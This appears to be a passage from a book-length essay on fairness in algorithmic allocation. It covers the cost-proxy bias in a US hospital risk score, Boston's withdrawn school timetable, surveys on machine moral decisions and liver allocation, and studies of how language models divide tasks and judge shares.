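The patients' complaint about age is partly about what the score measures. A better-known case from the United States was almost entirely about that. Laufer and colleagues' example of a program that used costs as a proxy for needs comes from a 2019 study by the physician Ziad Obermeyer and his colleagues. American hospitals and insurers used such programs to find patients with complicated illnesses and offer them extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments.

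Obermeyer and colleagues obtained the scores of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at one large hospital, along with records of their health. The hospital automatically selected patients in the top 3 per cent for the care programme and asked doctors to consider many of the others. The scoring software did not use race as an input, but at the cut-off for automatic selection, Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score, with an average of 4.8 chronic conditions compared with 3.8.

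This happened because the program predicted how much each patient would cost the following year. Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions, because they received less care. The program predicted costs about equally well for both groups, so checking its accuracy would not have revealed the problem, which was the choice to predict cost.

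To measure the effect, Obermeyer and colleagues trained new versions of the program on the same data and changed only the target. Black patients made up 14.1 per cent of the top 3 per cent when the program predicted total costs, and 26.7 per cent when it predicted the number of active chronic conditions. The company that made the original program then repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients and found the same problem. A version that predicted a combination of health and costs removed 84 per cent of the difference in illness between Black and white patients with the same score.

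Within days of the study, regulators in New York asked UnitedHealth, whose subsidiary sold the program, either to show that the program did not discriminate or to stop using it. In 2024 the federal health department issued a rule requiring providers that receive federal money to make reasonable efforts to identify and reduce discrimination by such tools.

An outside check could settle this case more easily than the liver dispute, because hardly anyone defended the result. The programme was meant to help people with the greatest health needs, so the researchers could compare the scores with a better measure of need and show that they failed by the programme's own standard. If an insurer had openly aimed to save money, predicting costs would have been sensible. The objection would then have been to the aim, and comparing scores could not have settled whether that aim was acceptable.

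The replacement target, a count of chronic conditions, also has flaws. It gives mild high blood pressure the same weight as kidney failure, and it misses undiagnosed illnesses, which are probably more common among people who see doctors less. The sickest patients are also not always the ones a nurse's visits would help most. A hospital that could predict who would gain most from extra care would face the same choice between need and benefit as the liver scheme.

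### Boston's school timetable

In 2017 Boston's school system was spending more than $100 million a year on transport, and it held a competition for better bus routes. The winners were Arthur Delarue, Sébastien Martin and Dimitris Bertsimas, the operations researcher who had helped define the price of fairness. Their routes let the city remove about 50 buses and save about $5 million a year. The city then asked them to work on the harder problem of when each school should start.

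Start times affect costs because one bus can serve several schools if their days begin at different times. Suppose three schools each need 10 buses. If all start at 8:30, the city needs 30 buses. If they start at 7:30, 8:30 and 9:30, 10 buses can serve all three, but one school has to start at 7:30. A program for this problem gives each school a start time and adds up two kinds of score. One depends on how well the time suits a single school's pupils, and the other on whether each pair of schools can share buses.

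Officials wanted teenagers to start school later, because there is good medical evidence that early starts deprive them of sleep. They also wanted fewer young children to finish after 4 p.m., when it is nearly dark in a Boston winter. In December 2017 the School Committee unanimously approved a policy with these priorities. Under the timetable that followed, the share of high-school students starting before 8 a.m. would have fallen from 74 per cent to about 6 per cent, and the share of elementary pupils finishing after 4 p.m. from 33 per cent to about 15 per cent.

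But with teenagers starting later, younger children had to take the early slot. Around 85 per cent of schools would have changed their hours, and some elementary schools would have started at about 7:15. The two priorities did not account for the difficulty of getting a six-year-old to school at that hour, or for working parents having to pay for a whole afternoon of childcare because school finished so early. Many parents protested. Opponents also argued that the plan would be hardest on poorer families, whose jobs tend to have fixed hours. The superintendent withdrew the plan about two weeks after the announcement.

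The buses could have run to the new timetable, and the teenagers would have started later, so none of this was a failure of prediction. Kade Crockford of the American Civil Liberties Union and Joi Ito, then director of the MIT Media Lab, argued in the *Boston Globe* that people should not blame an algorithm for doing what school officials had asked of it.

After speaking to the designers, Ito later reconsidered who would have lost out. He wrote that the existing timetable had favoured schools with whiter and richer pupils, and that the computed one would have shared the popular start times more equally. Families who gained from the old hours had an obvious reason to protest, whereas those who would have gained from the new ones had never experienced them and had less reason to come to a meeting. The protesters may still have been right about 7:15, but their number was a poor measure of how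 many people the plan would have hurt.

In their own 2019 account, Bertsimas, Delarue and Martin present the program as a way for a school district to explore the trade-offs between its priorities and pick the times that best meet the community's needs. They count the committee's unanimous vote as a result of their work. The vote showed agreement that teenagers should sleep later, but it came before most parents had seen their own school's new hours. This fits Lindblom's claim that people discover their priorities by choosing between particular policies. A district could have published several complete timetables, with every school's hours, before the vote.

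The designers could also have added a penalty for each hour by which a school's start time moved. Parents had arranged jobs, childcare and bedtimes around the old hours, so the disruption harmed them, and a timetable that changed fewer schools' hours might not have been withdrawn. But the penalty would also have protected whatever advantages the richer schools already had. An auditor could calculate how many families at each income level would gain or lose under a penalty of any size, but the school committee would still have to decide how much disruption to accept for a fairer timetable. After the withdrawal, the schools kept hours that nobody had thoroughly reformed in about thirty years, and most high-school students still started before eight.

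## Experiments with people and with language models

Boston's parents might have protested just as much if a committee had drawn up the same school hours by hand. The records can't show whether they would have, because the city announced only one timetable, which a program had computed. In an experiment, researchers can describe the same decision to two groups of people and change only whether they say a person or a program made it.

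### The same decision by a person or a computer

Bigman and Gray, in *People Are Averse to Machines Making Moral Decisions* (2018), ran a series of such experiments with people in the United States and Canada, whom they recruited online. Usually about 240 people took part, for 20 or 30 cents each. Half read that a human would make a serious decision, and half read that a computer would. They then rated from 1 to 5 how acceptable it was for that human or computer to decide:

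| Decision | Human | Computer | Gap in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life-and-death choices while driving | 4.33 | 2.80 | 1.60 |
| Granting parole | 3.42 | 1.80 | 1.61 |
| Drone strike that kills four children | 2.77 | 1.65 | 1.03 |
| Risky operation, and the child dies | 2.81 | 1.91 | 0.79 |
| The same operation, and the child recovers | 3.43 | 2.71 | 0.62 |

A standard deviation measures how widely people's ratings spread, and psychologists usually call a gap of 0.8 standard deviations large. People preferred the human even when the human and the computer made the same decision and it turned out well, so their objection was not only that computers might decide badly.

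Some of the stories were worded in the human's favour. The parole committee consisted of legal experts, mental health experts and members of the community, while the alternative was a supercomputer that government agencies used for calculations. That story also stressed the emotional testimony of victims. The version where the child dies described the computer as "totally lacking in emotional compassion" and the doctor as having plenty of it. But the gap also appeared in the drone and recovery stories in the table, which had no such descriptions.

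Bigman and Gray think people object because computers seem to lack a full mind. In the parole experiment, people rated the computer's ability to think at 2.73 and its ability to feel at 1.20, against 3.88 and 3.70 for the committee. Such ratings statistically accounted for part of the gap in acceptability in some experiments and nearly all of it in others. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because those experiments only measured people's views about minds alongside their other answers. When Bigman and Gray gave the medical computer an expressive voice and had it describe its emotions, people rated its ability to feel somewhat higher, but its acceptability barely rose, from 2.29 to 2.43. They suggest that a computer with feelings is also unnerving, which may have cancelled out the benefit.

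Better performance made more difference, at least when people could compare the doctor and the computer. Only 7 per cent of people chose the computer when both succeeded 75 per cent of the time, but 72 per cent chose it when its success rate was 95 per cent. When separate groups each read about only one of them, the computer with the 95 per cent success rate scored 2.63, lower than the 2.94 for the doctor with the 75 per cent rate. A health service that announces a new program without saying how well the old method worked may therefore meet avoidable resistance.

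Bigman and Gray repeated the drone experiment themselves with the same result, but later work by others suggests that the aversion depends on what the machine decides. Laakasuo and colleagues (2023) found that people accepted a human nurse forcing medication on a patient but not a robot nurse doing so. Participants accepted either nurse disobeying an order that would violate the patient's autonomy.

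### Is it the computer or the maximising?

None of those stories involves dividing something between people who all want it. Dietvorst and Bartels (2022), in *Consumers Object to Algorithms Making Morally Relevant Tradeoffs*, come closer to allocation and offer a different explanation. They asked 707 people about a health insurer's decisions. People thought an algorithm was more likely than an employee (by 0.83 points on a five-point scale) to decide by maximising some measured outcome and ignoring everything else.

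Another 706 people rated how likely they would be to leave an insurer that began using an algorithm. The average was 1.81 out of 5 if the algorithm chose who received advertisements, and 3.38 if it decided whether to cover a prescribed medicine. People were also more inclined to leave when they thought maximising was the wrong way to make the decision. These ratings measure only what people said they would do.

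Dietvorst and Bartels described to participants allocations between two groups of people, such as who gets the last table in a restaurant and whom a helicopter rescues first in a flood. They told participants that a human and an algorithm were equally accurate at making these decisions. The more strongly participants felt that a decision involved right and wrong, the more they preferred that the human make it.

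In a final experiment, people also objected to a human employee who was trained to maximise outcomes. So people seem to object partly to the kind of objective, and they would also object to an official who applied 3a + b by hand. Similarly, Myers and Everett, in *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian* (2025), found in four studies with 2,604 people that participants expected AI advisers on moral questions to be more utilitarian than human ones, and distrusted advisers who were utilitarian. The objective can't be the whole explanation, though, because Shryock (2025), in *People are skeptical of AI's role in moral decision-making, study finds*, reports that people preferred a human adviser even when the AI gave identical advice.

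If people assume that a program can consider only one total, an agency can correct them by pointing to the program's constraints, such as a minimum supply for district B. They may still dislike the program, but they would then be judging how it actually works.

### A survey about livers

Drezga-Kleiminger, Demaree-Cotton and colleagues (2023), in *Should AI allocate livers for transplant?*, surveyed 200 people in the United Kingdom through a website for research participants, and kept the 172 who passed two attention checks. Of these, 69 per cent found using AI in liver allocation acceptable. The survey asked a different question from Bigman and Gray, whose result looks like the opposite. People can accept the "use of AI" and still want a doctor or a committee to make the final decision, and 87 per cent wanted a transplant committee to be able to override the program. When Bigman and Gray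 offered 100 people a choice for the risky operation, 64 wanted a doctor with a computer's advice, 32 wanted the doctor alone and only 4 wanted the computer alone. The liver survey also deliberately avoided asking people to compare AI with a human, and its designers thought this might have made the answers more favourable.

Most people in the survey expected AI to be more consistent than humans and less biased. Most also expected it to miss the details of individual cases and to make healthcare less human. When asked to divide 100 points among five qualities of a decision-maker, respondents gave the most to accuracy and the least to empathy, which counts against the idea that people mainly want a decision-maker who can feel.

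The survey then listed 13 facts about patients and asked which should affect priority:

- **Most people accepted:** urgency, chance of survival, years of life gained, being younger, quality of life, taking medication as prescribed in future, and drinking less alcohol, both in the past and in future.
- **Most people rejected:** past crime, future crime, future contribution to society, social disadvantage and gender.

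People gave nearly the same answers whether they imagined a committee or an AI applying the list. Most wanted youth to count in a patient's favour, whereas the British scheme's Transplant Benefit Score tends in practice to rank older patients higher. Respondents were also not asked how much each factor should count, so a programmer could not use their answers to rank a younger patient against a more urgent older one.

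Seventy people preferred to train such a program on past human decisions, 60 preferred to program it with specific objectives, and 42 were neutral. A ten-person difference in a sample this small is no evidence of a public preference. Training on past decisions avoids an argument about how to weight the objectives, but it copies the committees' prejudices along with their priorities. It also makes reform harder, since a health service that wanted to help a neglected group would have to add an objective anyway.

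About 10 per cent of participants said they would be less likely to donate their organs if AI took part in allocation. Drezga-Kleiminger and colleagues point out that a fall of that size in donations would be serious, though some of these people might not have donated anyway. Britain has far too few donor livers, so a better allocation program could still lead to more deaths if it put off enough donors.

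### Taking the weights from the public

Freedman, Borg and colleagues (2020), in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, went further and used people's answers to change a program. In a kidney exchange, someone who wants to give a kidney to a relative but is not a match can give it to a stranger, whose own willing donor gives one in return. A program looks for the swaps that produce the most transplants. The method had four steps:

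1. One group of people said which facts about patients could properly affect priority. The researchers used three of these: age, drinking habits and general health.
2. A second group chose between imaginary patients. Each patient was 30 or 70 years old, had one drink a month or five a day, and was either otherwise healthy or had skin cancer in remission. That makes eight kinds of patient.
3. The researchers used the choices to estimate a weight for each kind.
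4. The program used the weights to choose between sets of swaps that gave equally many transplants.

The third step uses a standard formula for paired choices:

> chance that people choose patient i over patient j = wᵢ / (wᵢ + wⱼ)

If 80 per cent choose the first patient, her weight is four times the second's.

Suppose one pair could swap kidneys with either of two others, but not both. Either swap produces two transplants, so a program that only counts transplants scores them equally. If one of the two competing patients is 30 and rarely drinks, and the other is 70 and drinks heavily, the first gets the kidney under the weights. In simulations, the exact values of the weights mattered little as long as they ranked patients in the same order. But using the weights noticeably changed which kinds of patient got a kidney, compared with using no priorities.

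Because the weights only break ties, nobody has to decide whether one patient with a weight of 4 is worth more than three patients with a weight of 1. But a tie-breaker also turns a narrow majority into a fixed rule. If 51 per cent of people preferred one kind of patient to another, that kind would win every tie with the other. A weighted lottery would reflect the split in opinion better.

In *WeBuildAI*, Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) worked with a Pittsburgh charity whose volunteers collect surplus food and take it to organisations that feed people in need. The nearest organisation is convenient for the volunteer, but a more distant one may serve a poorer neighbourhood. Those affected by the allocation, including donors, volunteers, recipient organisations and staff, each helped to build models of their own priorities. They could choose between possible recipients or write rules.

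For each donation, every person's model ranks the recipients, and higher-ranked recipients get more points. With three recipients, for example, first place could earn 2 points, second place 1 and third place none. The program recommends those with the most points. This method, called a Borda count, always gives a ranking, but it fails the last of Arrow's conditions because removing one recipient can change which of two others ranks higher. When Lee and colleagues tried the program on past donations, it allocated more food to poorer areas than the staff had. Taking part also made participants more aware of how the program worked and exposed inconsistencies in the charity's own decisions.

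### Are popular weights right?

A weight is not right just because most people chose it. If a survey found that people preferred to save white patients, no health service should program that preference into its system. Freedman and colleagues partly guarded against this by first asking people which facts were acceptable to use, but a prejudiced public could answer that question wrongly too.

The way a survey asks for choices can also make people appear to have preferences they do not have. Someone who would rather toss a coin between two kidney patients cannot say so if she has to pick one. The Moral Machine, a large online experiment, asked whom a self-driving car should save in a crash, and seemed to show that people favoured those of high social status. Cosmos' *How morally egalitarian are we?* describes follow-up results in which people preferred equal treatment on status, sex and fitness,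 though not on everything.

Other answers may rest on beliefs that doctors could check. A person might rank the heavy drinker second because she thinks the new kidney would fail sooner in him, or because she thinks he deserves it less. If she is judging how long the kidney will last, a medical prediction would be better than her guess. If the program already includes that prediction, also giving weight to her answer counts the risk of failure twice.

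Researchers also have to decide whom to ask. The public pays for transplants and donates the organs, but patients know more about waiting for a transplant. The Pittsburgh project included recipient organisations, but somebody still had to decide how much their votes counted relative to the staff's. That decision sets another weight, and using another survey to make it would again require deciding whom to ask.

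Public weights are still better than weights that a programmer makes up without telling anyone. They give people who lose out under a rule some evidence that others considered the matter, which weights inferred from past allocations may not do. An agency could publish them as a proposal, calculate who would gain and lose, and ask the public again.

### Language models that hand out work

The programs discussed so far all have a written objective, or at least weights that somebody could write down. A language model can allocate resources without either. Researchers can observe what such a model does, whether or not it is a moral agent.

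*Social Welfare Function Leaderboard* (Shi, Ma and colleagues, October 2025) reports a test of 20 language models. Over many rounds, each model gave out questions, mostly in mathematics and general knowledge, to 12 smaller language models of varying ability. The test treats each question as a chance to work, so a recipient with more questions counts as better off. There were 63 sequences of 50 questions each.

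The return is the number of correct answers divided by their cost, which rises with the length of the answers. Equality is 1 minus the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality, so it is 1 if everyone gets the same number of tasks. If six of the 12 recipients shared all the tasks equally and the others got none, it would be 0.5. The overall score multiplies equality by return. Shi and colleagues also tested simple rules that need no language model to choose the recipient:

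| Allocator | Equality | Return | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule: whoever has had the fewest tasks | 0.96 | 38.9 | 36.5 |
| Rule: recipients with the highest returns so far | 0.25 | 122.2 | 31.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 (best score of any model) | 0.59 | 53.9 | 30.1 |
| Hunyuan-TurboS (highest return of any model) | 0.45 | 69.5 | 28.1 |
| Random choice | 0.82 | 33.8 | 27.6 |
| GPT-5-High (lowest score of any model) | 0.42 | 44.3 | 18.0 |

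Random choice outperformed 15 of the 20 models. Shi and colleagues conclude that most models have a strong utilitarian tendency, because they accept severe inequality for the sake of productivity. The models did distribute work unequally, but a model that prioritised productivity should have achieved a much higher return, since a simple rule achieved 122 and no model got above 70. GPT-5-High's return was only about 5 points higher than that of the rule favouring whoever had received the fewest tasks, and it distributed work far less equally.

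Some of the inequality may come from errors in judging who was good at the work, rather than from the models' values. The models started with a public rating of each recipient, and the models that ranked highest as general chatbots tended to keep relying on these ratings when actual results contradicted them. All the models also had access to only the last three rounds of history.

"Utilitarian" is also an odd word for this trade-off, because a recipient's well-being here is its number of tasks. However a model divides 50 tasks, the total is 50, so a utilitarian would have no reason to prefer one division unless the answers also benefited somebody. The test compares output and equality. Multiplying the two is also a value judgement, and it affects the ranking, since Hunyuan-TurboS would lead the models on return alone and Kimi-K2 would lead on equality alone.

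The results changed with the instructions. When DeepSeek-V3 had to explain each choice in a single sentence, the equality of its allocations fell from 0.59 to 0.45 and their return rose. This is worrying because an agency might shorten the answers to save money and unintentionally change who gets what.

Shi and colleagues also tried persuasion on ten of the models. Threatening a penalty for inequality, or promising a reward for equality, raised equality by 0.08 on average and lowered the return by 6 or 7 points. Appeals to social norms or to the value of fairness had less effect. The researchers present this influence as a weakness in the models, but a user who threatens to penalise inequality is also telling the model what they want, and a model that ignored this would be harder to use.

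### Language models that judge their own share

A later study seems to show almost the reverse. In *Fair Like Us?* (September 2026), Han, Hosseini and colleagues gave seven models the same questions that 150 people had answered, for 1,500 answers per model. The model plays one of four pirates dividing ten pieces of treasure. In one example, its trophy and jacket are worth $73 to it, out of a total of $236. It must then answer whether this share is acceptable or, in other versions, whether it would like to swap with another pirate.

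The study uses several standards of fairness. A division is proportional if every pirate gets at least a quarter of the treasure by their own valuation, here $59. It is envy-free, a stricter standard, if no pirate would rather have another's share. These standards are often impossible to meet when the items can't be divided, so there are weaker versions. One allows envy as long as removing a single item from the other pirate's share would eliminate it.

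Models and people ranked these standards in roughly the same order. Most models nearly always accepted envy-free divisions but accepted the weaker kinds less often than people did. For one set of divisions, where the pirates could see all four shares, people accepted their own share 86 per cent of the time, while the three most advanced models accepted theirs between 14 and 19 per cent of the time.

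All the models accepted more than 80 per cent of the swaps that would benefit both pirates, while people accepted fewer than half. People sometimes agreed to a swap that helped the other pirate at their own expense. Most models never did, and three of them were more likely than people to choose a swap that helped only themselves. Some of the people's generosity may have been accidental, caused by carelessly misreading the values of the treasure.

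Strict standards are compatible with self-interest in this study because each model is judging its own share. Refusing anything less than an envy-free division is a demand for more treasure as well as for fairness. When models could see only their own share, the only kind of division that most of them consistently accepted gave them at least half the treasure, although there were three other pirates. Han and colleagues did not ask the models to judge divisions in which they had no share.

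That is also why the two sets of results need not conflict. In the work experiment, the model is like an official who divides water between districts and whose own share isn't affected. In the pirate experiment, it is like a resident of district B. An official may divide water very unequally for the sake of the harvest and still complain if her own taps run dry. The choice of models doesn't fully explain the difference, because both experiments tested versions of Gemini 2.5 and DeepSeek-R1.

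The wording of the question had a large effect here too. Han and colleagues examined the written reasoning of three models. When the models could see only one share and were asked whether it was acceptable, their reasoning mostly checked whether it was at least a quarter of the total. When they were asked whether they wanted to swap, it mostly concerned their own gain, unless the division was already envy-free. An agency may therefore get a different standard of fairness, without having chosen it, depending on whether it asks a model "Is this share acceptable?" or "Should these two people swap?"

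Han and colleagues also trained two models on the human answers to see whether they would become more like people. One mostly learned to give the most common answer, and the other got much worse at the swap questions. People disagree in hard cases, and a program that always gives the majority's answer hides that disagreement. A strict standard also has drawbacks, because a model that negotiates for someone and rejects every division that is not envy-free may turn down a deal she would gladly have taken.

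### The same moral question in different words

A solver gives the same answer to the same formula whatever the tone of the request. In *Incoherent by Design?* (August 2026), Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum tested whether language models are as consistent when they reason about morality. They wrote four scenarios. In one, a library service with little money must choose between its busy branches and its small ones. In another, a hospital director must choose between care for 10 dying children and a screening clinic that would save 50 adults a year.

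For each of four scenarios, the researchers wrote three prompts that appealed to moral rules, three to consequences and three to good character. They gave all 36 prompts to three small models, translated the answers into formal logic and looked for contradictions between answers to the same type of prompt.

The study's headline figure is a contradiction rate of up to 78 per cent, or seven of nine pairs of answers. This highest rate came from prompts about moral rules in a scenario where someone lies to a mother with dementia about her husband's death. Across all scenarios and types of prompt, 19 of 108 pairs conflicted, or about 18 per cent. In the library scenario, the closest to the reservoir problem, only one of 27 pairs conflicted.

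Even that contradiction is doubtful. One prompt said that money for small rural branches would do far more good than money for the city. Another said that spreading the money evenly would overwhelm the busy branches and reduce library use overall. The model's first answer favoured the small branches, and its second allowed that favouring the busy ones might be justified. Someone who cares about consequences ought to change her mind when the predicted consequences change. Some of the other contradictions depend on how Nokhiz and colleagues turned hedged prose into logic. In one pair, the first answer says that the right choice depends on motives and consequences, and the second says that it depends on weighing honesty against harm, which most readers would see as a difference in emphasis.

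The three models are also much smaller than the leading ones of 2026, and the 20 models in the work experiment date from 2025 or earlier. Newer models may be more consistent, or may have different tendencies. No one gained or lost anything from the models' choices in these experiments, so the results are a poor guide to how a model would handle a real waiting list. An agency that wanted to use a model could test it more directly by describing the same patients or districts in twenty different ways, keeping every fact the same, and counting how often the allocation changed. It would have to repeat the test each time the developer updated the model.
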